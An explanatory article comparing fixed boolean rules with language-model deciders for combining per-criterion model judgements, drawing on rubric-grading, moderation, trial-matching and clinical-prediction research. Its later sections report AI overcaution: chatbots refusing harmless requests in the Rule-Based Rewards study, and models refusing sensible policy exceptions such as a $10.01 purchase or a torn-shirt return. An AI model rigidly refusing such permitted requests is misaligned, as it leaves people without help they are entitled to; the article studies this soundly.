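# Combining several model judgements into one verdict: a language model or fixed boolean rules

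## How a decision is split into criteria and put back together

Developers use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to make judgements as well as to write text. They ask a model whether an answer is correct, whether a post breaks a platform's policy or whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial, and then act on the reply. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the use of language models for scoring, ranking or selection. Many of these decisions have several parts. A developer can ask the model for the whole decision in one question, or split it into smaller questions and combine the answers. The answers can be combined by a fixed logical rule written in code or by another call to a language model. Developers use both methods, and there are serious arguments for each.

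### A running example and the vocabulary

Suppose a shop lets a model draft replies to customers who want a refund, and checks every draft before it goes out. The shop has four requirements:

- C1: the reply states the correct refund deadline.
- C2: the reply cites the policy behind the deadline.
- C3: the reply reveals no personal data.
- C4: the tone is polite.

The rule is to send a draft if C1 AND C3 AND (C2 OR C4). The draft must meet the deadline and privacy criteria and at least one of the citation and politeness criteria.

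Each requirement is a **criterion**. A model's answer on one criterion, usually yes or no but sometimes a probability, is a **sub-judgement**. The **combiner** turns the sub-judgements into the final decision or score, called the **verdict**. The shop's formula is a **boolean rule**, a fixed combiner built from AND, OR, NOT and counts, which always gives the same verdict for the same sub-judgements. An **LLM decider** is a language model used as the combiner, and it receives the sub-judgements with or without the original case. A **single-pass judge** reads the case and all the criteria at once and returns a verdict without separate sub-judgements. Any of these can make two kinds of error. A **false pass** accepts a case that should fail, and a **false fail** rejects one that should pass.

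A **rubric** is a written list of criteria, often with weights. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds. Holistic rubrics yield one overall judgement, analytic rubrics grade each dimension separately, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. A boolean rule needs either atomic criteria or a cut-off that turns a grade into a yes or a no.

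In research on training, **explicit aggregation** means scoring each criterion separately and combining the results by formula, most often a weighted sum. **Implicit aggregation** means having a judge score in a single pass, with the list of criteria in its instructions. A weighted sum allows **compensation**, where meeting some criteria can make up for failing another, but an AND does not.

### Why developers split decisions

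The simplest reason to split a decision into criteria is that a small question is easier to answer than a large one. Malaquias Jr. (2026), whose *Prosa* tests chatbots on real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that an overall score makes the judge merge many dimensions into one number, which obscures the reasoning and requires a strong model to be reliable.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes the same point statistically. It considers a judge that compares two answers on K criteria at once. The overall comparison adds up the gaps between the answers on each criterion, each multiplied by that criterion's weight. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity, scales with the square of that weight. If every weight is 1/K, one overall comparison therefore carries on the order of 1/K² as much information about a given criterion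 as a comparison on that criterion alone. For the shop's four criteria, that is roughly a sixteenth. The analysis is informal and assumes that the judge is no noisier when comparing answers on one criterion than on all of them together.

Separate answers also show where a judge is weak, which an overall score would hide. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, the judge caught 70% of the true cases of brevity and 14% of the true cases of verbosity.

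A criterion written in ordinary language can contain a boolean rule, so designers can choose how finely to split a decision. In a grading prompt printed in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge receives one rubric item per call and is asked for an explanation and a true-or-false field. An item with several parts counts as true only if all the parts hold, unless the parts are just examples after words like "such as". The model therefore applies an AND rule, with that exception, within a single sub-judgement.

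Splitting a criterion further can show where models disagree without reducing the disagreement. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) split a criterion that combined a language requirement with a vague clause about methodology. Agreement among eight models on the combined criterion was 0.475, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. After the split, the models agreed perfectly on whether a paper was in English, but their agreement on the methodology clause was 0.416.

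Four uses of splitting a decision into criteria recur in the literature. Some developers use it to grade answers. HealthBench, a test of medical question answering, checks each criterion separately and then combines the results, as *RubricEval* (2026) describes. Others use the combined score as a reward when they train a model. Platforms moderate content against policies with many clauses. Researchers screen published studies for systematic reviews or patients for clinical trials. People automate screening because it is slow. Huotala and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks for one systematic review and about 89 seconds of human attention per paper screened, with thousands of papers to screen.

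### Three designs

In **design A** and **design B**, a model answers each criterion. The verdict then comes from a boolean rule in design A and from an LLM decider in design B. **Design C** is the single-pass judge.

*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) presents a software library for building composite judges, including fixed combiners that take a mean, median or maximum and judges that read the output of earlier judges. A developer can swap one for the other in a line or two of code, so there is no technical reason to prefer a language model or a fixed rule.

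Real systems often fall between B and C. The moderation prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) has the model answer yes or no for each policy and then state a final decision in the same output. The patient-matching system in *Toward an AI Reasoning-Enabled System for Patient-Clinical Trial Matching* (2025) likewise has a model go through the inclusion and exclusion criteria and then recommend "eligible now", "not eligible" or "need more information". *VERDI* (2026) extracts claims, checks them and aggregates the results in one call.

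In such systems the model writes out its sub-judgements, but the verdict may not depend on them. Huotala and colleagues point out that a language model produces its output piece by piece, each piece conditioned on what came before. If the overall decision comes before the answers on the criteria, it can contradict them. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, counts a procedure as more than one-shot scoring only if a later assessment uses the result of an earlier check, which is a sensible test for design B too.

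### The basic boolean rules

Three operations do most of the work. For two criteria X and Y:

| X | Y | X AND Y | X OR Y | NOT Y | X AND NOT Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Most screening follows the pattern in the last column. Huotala and colleagues gave their models rules such as (IC1 AND IC2 AND IC3) AND NOT (EC1 OR EC2), where IC stands for an inclusion criterion and EC for an exclusion criterion. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) gives a small medical example. A trial admits patients aged 18 to 65 whose HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, is below 7.0 and who have had no chemotherapy. A 45-year-old with a value of 6.8 and no chemotherapy qualifies, but the same patient would be excluded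 if they had had chemotherapy.

A **count** requires at least k of n criteria to hold. AND is the case where k equals n, and OR is the case where k equals 1. A **veto** is a criterion whose failure decides the verdict regardless of the other criteria. In the shop's rule, C1 and C3 are both vetoes. Developers can also write a veto into a model's prompt, as in the moderation prompt of *GMP* (2026), where any violation marked as forbidden makes the text unsafe.

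In a **decision tree**, each answer determines which question comes next. The shop could check C3, then C1, and reject as soon as either fails. If both hold, it would check C2 and accept if that holds, and otherwise accept only if C4 holds. This tree gives the same verdicts as the formula, but it can use fewer model calls because it stops once the verdict is settled. Of the sixteen combinations of answers on four criteria, three pass.

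Written policies are more complicated than this, but much of the complication reduces to the same operations. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks public moderation policies from platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 atomic rules and 92 relations between them. In an override, an exception defeats a prohibition. For example, posts depicting violence are banned unless they condemn it, which is X AND NOT Y. In gating, one rule applies only when another condition holds, such as the poster celebrating the violence, which is X AND Y. When rules are independent, a post is in breach if it breaks either, which is X OR Y. The fourth relation, threshold, fits less neatly because one rule shifts the boundary at which another takes effect.

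Lu and colleagues also mark some cases as underdetermined, meaning that missing context could change the outcome. A two-valued rule has no value for "cannot tell", so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether an unknown counts as a pass or a fail, or sends the case to a person.

### Two drafts on which the rule and a decider may part

In the shop example, one draft gives the right deadline, cites the policy and is polite, but it repeats the customer's order number back to them. The model that checks C3 misclassifies the order number as personal data and outputs "fail". The rule then blocks the draft, although sending it would have harmed nobody. An LLM decider might override this false fail and approve the draft.

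A language model acting as the decider could correct a mistaken sub-judgement only if it saw more than the fixed rule does. If it receives only four bare answers, it cannot tell that the "personal data" was an order number the customer already had. It needs the draft, or at least the explanation that came with the sub-judgement. Design B therefore covers both deciders that see only the answers and deciders that see more, and the case for using a decider rests mostly on letting it see the draft.

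Another draft is fluent, courteous, properly sourced and free of personal data, but it gets the deadline wrong. It fails C1, so the rule correctly blocks it. A decider might pass it because it meets the other criteria. That would be a false pass, and it would harm the customer if they relied on the date.

Each draft meets three of the four criteria. With equal weights, their scores add up to the same total, so no cut-off on that total can send the harmless draft and stop the wrong one.

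### What a contest of "rule against model" compares

A clean test of the combiner would compare design A with design B on the same sub-judgements, so that only the combining step differs. Many studies presented as comparing a rule with a model instead compare design A with design C, the single-pass judge, which neither splits the decision nor applies the rule. If design A does better, the splitting may be the reason, so these studies give only indirect evidence about design B.

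*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates trial criteria and patient records into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can hold together, then decides eligibility. Most of the systems it was compared with use a model to read the texts and decide directly. On 363 patient–trial pairs, with GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, the solver-based system reached an F1 score of 0.828, against 0.776 for the best model-only system. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of eligible pairs a system finds with the share of its finds that are right.) Another solver-based system scored only 0.700. The gap between the two solver-based systems is larger than the gap between the better one and the best model-only system, which suggests that the translation and the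 handling of missing facts matter at least as much as how the final decision is made.

The confusion can also make design C look better than it is. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared overall grading with separate grading of sub-criteria. On one dataset, GPT-4o's rank agreement with people was 0.536 for overall grading and 0.167 for separate grading. The paper combined the separate grades using Pareto dominance, a strict rule under which one text beats another only if it is at least as good on every sub-criterion and better on at least one. A single stray grade can change the result under this rule, so the low figure does not show that splitting is a mistake.

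Which text is split can affect accuracy more than whether any text is split. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested four prompts that ask whether a reference text supports an answer, each in a single call with no separate combiner. On ASQA, a set of questions whose references contain several answers, breaking the candidate answer into claims lowered accuracy by 7 to 16 points relative to judging it whole. Breaking up the reference raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points. The labels penalised omissions, which a list of the candidate's claims cannot show.

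Two studies come closer to isolating the combiner's effect. Huotala and colleagues compared the models' own overall decisions with decisions computed from the criteria. Average recall was 0.41 for the models' own decisions and 0.38 for the computed ones. But they also rewrote the prompt between the two runs, so this small difference can't be attributed to the combiner alone.

*Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of combining the same sub-judgements. GPT-4 labelled each criterion, and the researchers scored each trial from those labels, once with simple percentages and once with a language model. For excluding unsuitable trials, the model's eligibility score reached 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for the best single percentage. This is evidence that a language model combines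 the labels better than a simple percentage does. But a percentage differs from a boolean rule, because a patient who meets nine of ten inclusion criteria scores 90 percent and is still ineligible.

### Several criteria are not several judges

Some systems also put the same question to several models and combine their answers. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) splits a reference answer into separate assertions, asks three models whether the tested system's output states each one, and accepts the answer that at least two of them give. *SLR-Eval* (2026) collects nine judgements on each criterion and takes the majority.

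Three models asked about C1 are all estimating the same fact, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a vote is a reasonable way to reduce the error. Answers on C1, C2, C3 and C4, however, concern four different facts, so they can differ and all be right. A majority vote across them would send the draft by three to one, even though its deadline is wrong.

The choice between a fixed rule and a deciding model also arises when combining several judges. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), an entry in a biomedical question-answering contest, replaced majority voting over several models' answers with a separate language model that picks the best answer or writes a better one from the parts. The stated reason is that such a model can check an answer against the evidence, whereas a vote only counts how many models gave it.

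## The case for fixed boolean rules

People who favour fixed boolean rules argue that language models are good at reading, so they should answer small questions about the text. Ordinary code should then combine the answers, because that step is logic, which code does without mistakes. The case rests on the claims that models answer narrow questions better than broad ones, that a boolean rule states a policy exactly, and that the same sub-judgements always give the same verdict. Only the first claim needs experiments to settle it, and their results are mixed.

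### Narrow questions

The usual argument for fixed rules is that language models classify more accurately when the task is specific, such as deciding whether a text contains an apology, than when they have to rate a reply against a long policy. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) observed this in their work at OpenAI, described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. The shop example makes it plausible, since whether a reply gives the correct deadline has a definite answer, but two models may apply different standards when judging whether the reply is good enough to send.

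In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the rank correlation between model judges' scores was 0.35 when they scored answers on a few abstract dimensions and 0.82 when they used a fixed checklist for each question. These correlations measure agreement between the judges, who can agree and still be wrong.

*SLR-Eval* compared a model's judgements with those of two reviewers who checked software designs against yes-or-no criteria. The reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6% of 852 judgements, and a single model judgement agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time. On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, the majority of nine model judgements matched them in 95.8% of cases. On narrow questions like these, a model agrees with a person about as often as another person does. The test included no broad questions for comparison.

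*SCALES* (2026), a design for evaluation pipelines, gives another reason for splitting a decision into separate questions, which it calls an "error buffer". A model that misreads one question on a checklist is unlikely to misread every related question, so the share of yes answers stays stable. This supports splitting the decision but only weakly supports combining the answers with a boolean rule, because the buffer protects a share or an average. Under an AND, one misread question is enough to fail a case, as the draft with the order number showed.

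Many developers go further and give each criterion its own call to the model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They ran three models on nine sets of human-labelled cases, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call that still returned an answer on each criterion. The single call was slightly more accurate overall, by 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3 points for the three models. The two larger gains came from one set of learner essays, and without that set no model showed a clear difference either way. Both versions asked narrow questions, so the result is not evidence against asking them. It does suggest that the shop could ask about C1 to C4 in one call, for less money, and apply its rule to the four answers.

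One reason to use separate calls is the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a text may influence its answer on every criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in essay scoring. On one set of essays, the models' halo scores were between 0.07 and 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another set, the models scored between 0.27 and 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for human raters. These scores depend heavily on how researchers calibrate the measure, and the paper treats the question as unresolved.

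A narrow question also has to test for the errors that matter in the task. Checking an answer's claims one by one did badly in Zhang's experiment where omissions counted. But on a dataset of common misconceptions, where wrong answers contradict the reference and omissions don't matter, the same check did at least as well as judging the whole answer for all four models tested.

### Exactness and repeatability

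Under the shop's formula, politeness can never make up for a wrong date. A prompt to weigh the criteria sensibly leaves that open. Mu and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier training methods, in which guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" left the model to decide what harmful means. People also struggle with loose instructions. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country.

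Some policies already exist as rules, such as the decision rules that Cochrane, a network that produces medical reviews, publishes for assessing bias in trials. Others need work first, because a boolean rule can only be as exact as its criteria. *Autorubric* recommends yes-or-no criteria where a threshold is defensible and graded ones where differences of degree matter. For example, a deadline can be marked right or wrong, but politeness comes in degrees, so someone at the shop has to decide how much is enough.

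A fixed rule is also exactly repeatable, but only in the combining step. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent identical requests to their three models a second time, between 7% and 14% of the answers on individual criteria changed. Different answers may well lead the rule to a different verdict, but a changed verdict always comes from a changed sub-judgement, which a developer can look up. An LLM decider adds its own variation to that of the sub-judgements.

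Some newer models, called "decision models", reduce the variation in the sub-judgements. They return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers, not text. One, Perplexity's Decider, gave identical answers in two runs minutes apart. Another, Jev, changed about 3% of its answers at least once over five runs of a chemistry test.

### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

Rule-Based Rewards, a method that Mu and colleagues published in 2024, put much of this argument into practice. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program scores each of a model's replies and training pushes the model towards higher-scoring ones. The researchers wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests briefly and without lecturing, responds to people in distress with more care, and answers harmless requests that sound alarming.

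The method starts with 21 yes-or-no criteria, called propositions, such as whether a reply contains a short apology, states an inability to comply or criticises the user. A grader model receives the reply and instructions for one proposition, with a few examples, and answers yes or no. The method uses the grader's probability of "yes" as the probability that the proposition is true.

Rules then sort combinations of propositions into classes. In the paper's simplified example, where the chatbot should refuse a request, a reply is ideal if it refuses AND is NOT judgemental AND does NOT comply. It is less good if it refuses judgementally, and unacceptable if it complies. The working system has five classes, from ideal down to replies that contain disallowed content.

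Since the grader supplies probabilities, the system multiplies them to get the probability of each class. Suppose the grader gives 0.9 for "refuses", 0.2 for "judgemental" and 0.1 for "complies". The ideal class then gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.648, the less good class gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.162, and the unacceptable class gets 0.1. Scaled to add up to one, these are about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. If the grader were always certain, every probability would be 0 or 1 and multiplying would be exactly an AND. For probabilities between 0 and 1, multiplying treats the propositions as independent, which "refuses" and "complies" plainly are not.

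The final step turns all this into a reward:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpfulness reward comes from a separate model trained on human ratings of helpfulness. Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the kind of request. To find the weights, the researchers generated four replies of varying quality for each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the rules. They then looked for weights that made the better reply in each pair outscore the worse one by at least one point. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

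Rule-Based Rewards are only partly boolean, because the last step is a weighted sum. Boolean rules define the classes and decide which reply in a pair is better, but in the reward itself a judgemental refusal's helpfulness score could in principle offset its poor style. Fitting the weights discourages this, and it mostly worked. With the largest grader, the reward put a flawed reply above the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for requests that call for a flat refusal, and in 1.52% for requests that the chatbot should answer. The researchers used a boolean combiner for their own evaluation. They turned each probability into a yes or no with a cut-off, and counted a refusal as well styled only if it fell into the ideal class.

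In tests with human evaluators, the rule-based chatbot reached an F1 of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings. F1 here combines the share of replies free of disallowed content with the share of harmless requests the chatbot does not refuse. The chatbot trained on human ratings produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of harmless requests. The rule-based one avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and refused about 3% of harmless requests. A chatbot trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the rules improved F1 only slightly over having no safety training.

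This comparison was between two sources of feedback, so it is not evidence about how to combine judgements. The human ratings also contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation until the researchers fixed the data.

In the study, average accuracy on the individual propositions rose with the size of the grader. The smallest of the four graders scored 43.78%, worse than tossing a coin, and the next two scored 68.05% and 74.84%. The largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, scored 93.63%. Even that grader scored only 82.9% on whether the reply is complete and accurate, one of the broadest propositions, but it scored 99.6% on whether the reply uses threatening language. This fits the argument for narrow questions. The figures are probably slightly too high, since the researchers measured accuracy on the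 same labelled set that they used to tune the grader's prompts. They also expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as judging an essay, where explicit rules are difficult to write.

### Formulas against expert judgement

The idea that one party should supply the inputs and a formula should combine them is much older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared predictions by trained people with those of statistical formulas. The formulas generally did better. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed the next 25 years of research and found no study in which expert judgement beat a formula when both used the same codable information.

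One of Dawes's examples concerns 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Some years after admission, the faculty rated them on a five-point scale. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated at 0.19 with these later ones, though only 23 students had comparable ratings. A regression formula with three inputs (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three inputs on a common scale and added them up with equal weights, the correlation was 0.48.

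He and a colleague also tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each input raised or lowered the result. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome. The regression figures are for cases the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

| Outcome and judges | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, clinical psychologists | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
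| First-year grades, Illinois graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, Oregon graduate students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes concludes that people are better at picking out the relevant facts than at combining them, which they do badly. The clearest illustration is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The ratings barely correlated with how long patients survived, but the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival once a regression formula combined them. This is close to the contrast between designs A and B, because the doctors supplied the sub-judgements in both cases and could see the biopsy when they gave their own verdict.

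Even a formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicted better than the expert did, as it did for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists in one study. Formulas with random weights did about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from combining the inputs consistently and in the right direction, rather than from capturing the expert's policy without the lapses.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the later evidence in a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while human judges were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The human judges did relatively worse when the information included clinical interviews, which counts against the assumption that a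 judge with a richer view of the case will combine the evidence better.

These results don't show that the formulas predicted well. A correlation of 0.4 explains 16% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.2 explains 4%. Dawes quotes a dean who said "Twice nothing is nothing" to dismiss such a comparison.

### What carries over to language models

The point about consistency applies best to language models. A formula applies the same weights every time, while a person's judgement shifts with context, and the reruns by Rao and Callison-Burch show that language models' answers shift too. Studies of psychologists and admissions committees can't show whether models also share the human weakness at combining information. In the trial-matching experiment by Jin and colleagues, a language model combined labels better than simple percentages did, which is some evidence that models may not share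 it.

The formulas were also mostly weighted sums. They let good grades make up for a modest test score, which an AND does not allow, and they keep differences of degree that a yes-or-no criterion discards. Most of the studies measured how well a formula ranked people, whereas a boolean rule sorts cases into two groups. In one result closer to a boolean rule, loan officers had to pick which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and on average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

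Boolean rules can handle an input whose effect depends on the other inputs, which the older weighted sums cannot. Dawes argues that weighted sums work when each input points the same way whatever the others are, as higher grades do for admission. Policies often break this condition. For example, Mu and colleagues require a reply to encourage professional help if the user is thinking about self-harm, but treat the same encouragement as undesirable in a refusal to help with a crime, so no single weight suits both cases. They used a different list of features for each kind of request, and a boolean rule can handle the difference with one extra condition.

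The more important difference is that the psychologists were predicting something, while the shop is applying a policy that defines which drafts may go out. If the four sub-judgements are correct, the rule's verdict is correct by definition. For this kind of decision, that is a better argument for boolean rules than anything in the literature on prediction. But it holds only where the policy is the standard. If the shop's aim is to satisfy customers, its rule is a prediction about what satisfies them, and it could be a bad one.

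### The objection that the rule will be wrong

Whoever writes a fixed rule will leave things out or get them wrong. Dawes has a good answer for weighted sums: the exact weights matter surprisingly little. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. In one experiment, people estimated values that depended on products of an ellipse's size, shape and greyness, so any weighted sum had the wrong form. An equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for the people's estimates, even though they saw the right answer after every trial.

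Mu and colleagues similarly found that performance changed little when they replaced their fitted weights with round numbers chosen by hand. On medium-sized models, the two hand-set versions had F1 scores of 93.1 and 92.9, against 94.1 for the fitted weights, a difference within the margin of error. However, the hand-set versions generally refused more harmless requests.

Boolean rules are less forgiving of mistakes. If X and Y are unrelated and each holds half the time, writing AND instead of OR changes the verdict in half of all cases. But people can find such a mistake by inspecting the rule. The shop can list all sixteen combinations of answers and ask its staff whether the right three pass. With twenty criteria there are more than a million combinations, so the writer has to test the rule against sample cases instead. Letting a language model decide does not avoid the problem, because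 the model also applies some policy, which nobody has written down and which may change from one case to the next.

Writing a rule also makes people separate what they want from what is true. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about particular bullets and brought in ballistics experts to support their case. Two researchers instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, and asked the experts to rate the available bullets on those points alone. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. The formula was only partly responsible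 for this result, because any weighting would have picked one of the eight bullets that were not clearly inferior to another.

A missing exception is harder to deal with than a wrong weight. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though the formula had outperformed every clinician tested against it. The shop's rule makes an obvious error when it blocks a harmless draft over an order number, and an employee who sees this will not care much about the rule's average accuracy. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to select applicants, but all four used it only for the first screening and left the final choice to people.

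## The case for letting a language model decide

The argument for an LLM decider starts with mistakes that anybody looking at the case would catch, the kind that made the Ann Arbor hospital give up its formula. Supporters argue that nobody can write down every exception in advance, that criteria affect one another, and that some failures matter far more than others. They add that a model that reads the case can detect a wrong sub-judgement, whereas a fixed rule receives only the answers. The strength of this argument depends on what information the decider is given and on whether language models make the exceptions that a sensible person would.

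### What yes-or-no answers leave out

Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle because it burned their child's hand. The shop's model drafts a cheerful reply that gives the right deadline, cites the policy and reveals no personal data. The draft meets all four criteria, but any employee who read it would stop it. The shop could add a criterion about injuries, but only after somebody had thought of them, and the next case the criteria miss might involve a death or a lawsuit.

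A boolean rule can make one criterion depend on another, as the shop's rule does when it accepts a citation in place of a polite tone, but it can't make a criterion depend on a fact that no criterion covers. In the kettle case, the cheerful tone is a problem because of an injury that none of C1 to C4 covers.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how serious a failure is. A "no" on C1 might mean the deadline is wrong by a day or by a year. A "no" on C3 might mean the draft repeats the customer's own order number or includes someone else's bank details. The shop could split each "no" into minor and serious, but its rule would then have to cover 81 combinations instead of 16, and someone would still have to define "minor".

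Some sub-judgements are also wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how reliably leading models check individual criteria in research and coding tasks, and found substantial noise even in the advanced ones' judgements. Taking the majority of repeated answers helped consistently, but with diminishing returns.

Exact logic can't correct a wrong input. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model extracts the facts and a logic solver applies the policy to them. Formal logic significantly improved results on objective policies but helped little on subjective ones, because the model extracted some facts incorrectly. A language model that decides the verdict therefore has the most errors to catch on subjective policies, although better-worded questions might prevent some of them.

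### What the decider sees

A language model that decides the verdict might see only the labels (the answers on each criterion), the labels and the reasons for them, or the labels, the reasons and the original case. These variants differ greatly in what they can do.

With four yes-or-no criteria, a labels-only decider can receive sixteen different inputs. If it always gives the same verdict for the same labels, the shop could run it once on each input, record the verdicts, and use them as a boolean rule without further model calls. Otherwise, drafts with identical labels will get different verdicts for reasons unrelated to the drafts. A labels-only decider may still combine the labels more sensibly than whoever wrote the rule, for instance by treating a privacy failure as worse than a curt tone. This could be useful with a long list of criteria, because nobody will have thought about most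 of the combinations. But it can't correct an error in a label, as the draft with the order number showed.

Explanations can help the decider catch a wrong sub-judgement. If the explanation for C3 reads "the reply repeats the order number", the decider can spot the mistake, but not if the explanation mentions only "personal data". It also can't detect a fact that the explanation gets wrong, such as a 60-day deadline reported as 30 days. In the trial-matching study by Jin and colleagues, physicians checked GPT-4's explanations for 1,015 patient-criterion pairs and rated 87.8% correct, 9.7% partly correct and 2.6% incorrect. Explanations of that quality are usually a good guide, but they matter most when the sub-judgement is wrong, and in those cases the explanation may contain the same mistake.

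A decider that has the original case can check each sub-judgement against the text and correct false passes as well as false fails. It is also the only variant whose input would reliably include the burned hand. It won't catch every error. Jin and colleagues examined 26 incorrect predictions and found that about 31% missed something a reader could infer from the patient's notes, which a second reading might well catch. Another 27% came from ambiguous label definitions and 15% from a lack of medical knowledge, and a second call to the same model would probably repeat those errors.

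A decider that sees the whole case can form its own overall impression and give the sub-judgements little weight. Design B then works like design C but takes more steps.

### The broken leg

Meehl, whose 1954 book strengthened the case for formulas, also gave the best-known argument for overriding them. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick to the formula's prediction, which ignores broken legs because they are too rare to matter in the data behind it.

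This argument is narrower than the complaint that every case is unique, since most differences between cases don't matter. The broken leg justifies an override because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. The same is true of the burned hand. The order number is a little different, because the draft is ordinary and the rule received a wrong input, but the remedy is again for someone to look at the case and overrule the formula.

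The standard reply to the broken-leg argument is that people find too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula did so too often, so that their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005). They think experts should sometimes hand their cases to a formula that a smart eight-year-old could work out, and "submit to the child's will" by accepting the result.

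Overrides are worth allowing only if they prevent more harm than they cause, and the shop's two problem drafts show why that is uncertain. A decider that can override a failed check can pass the harmless draft with the order number, but it can also pass the fluent draft with the wrong deadline. To tell them apart, it has to work out which failure is real, and a good general impression of the draft doesn't help with that.

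### Whether language models make exceptions

The reply about broken legs concerns people, and language models may have the opposite fault of making too few exceptions. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave six scenarios to 303 people and to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each scenario stated a policy and described a case that broke it, with ten degrees of severity. In one, a friend baking a birthday cake asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. The models almost always refused to buy the flour, while 92.3% of the people bought it.

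People also took severity into account, as a decider is meant to. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% of participants refused the delivery, but when the customer lived only 0.01 miles outside, 59.6% approved it. The models mostly refused whatever the distance. Across the 60 combinations of scenario and severity, people refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

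One scenario closely resembles the shop's business. A company accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most participants (72.7%) would process the return, usually because the damage wasn't the customer's fault. The models refused in the vast majority of runs. One reasoned that the shirt was not in its original condition and so did not meet the policy. A boolean rule would have produced the same result.

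Changing the prompt did little. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to consider consequences, it generated an argument that going a cent over budget might upset the friend. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked much better, provided the examples included people's explanations as well as their decisions. After fine-tuning on 50 such examples, OpenAI's models made decisions closer to people's, even in scenarios unrelated to the examples.

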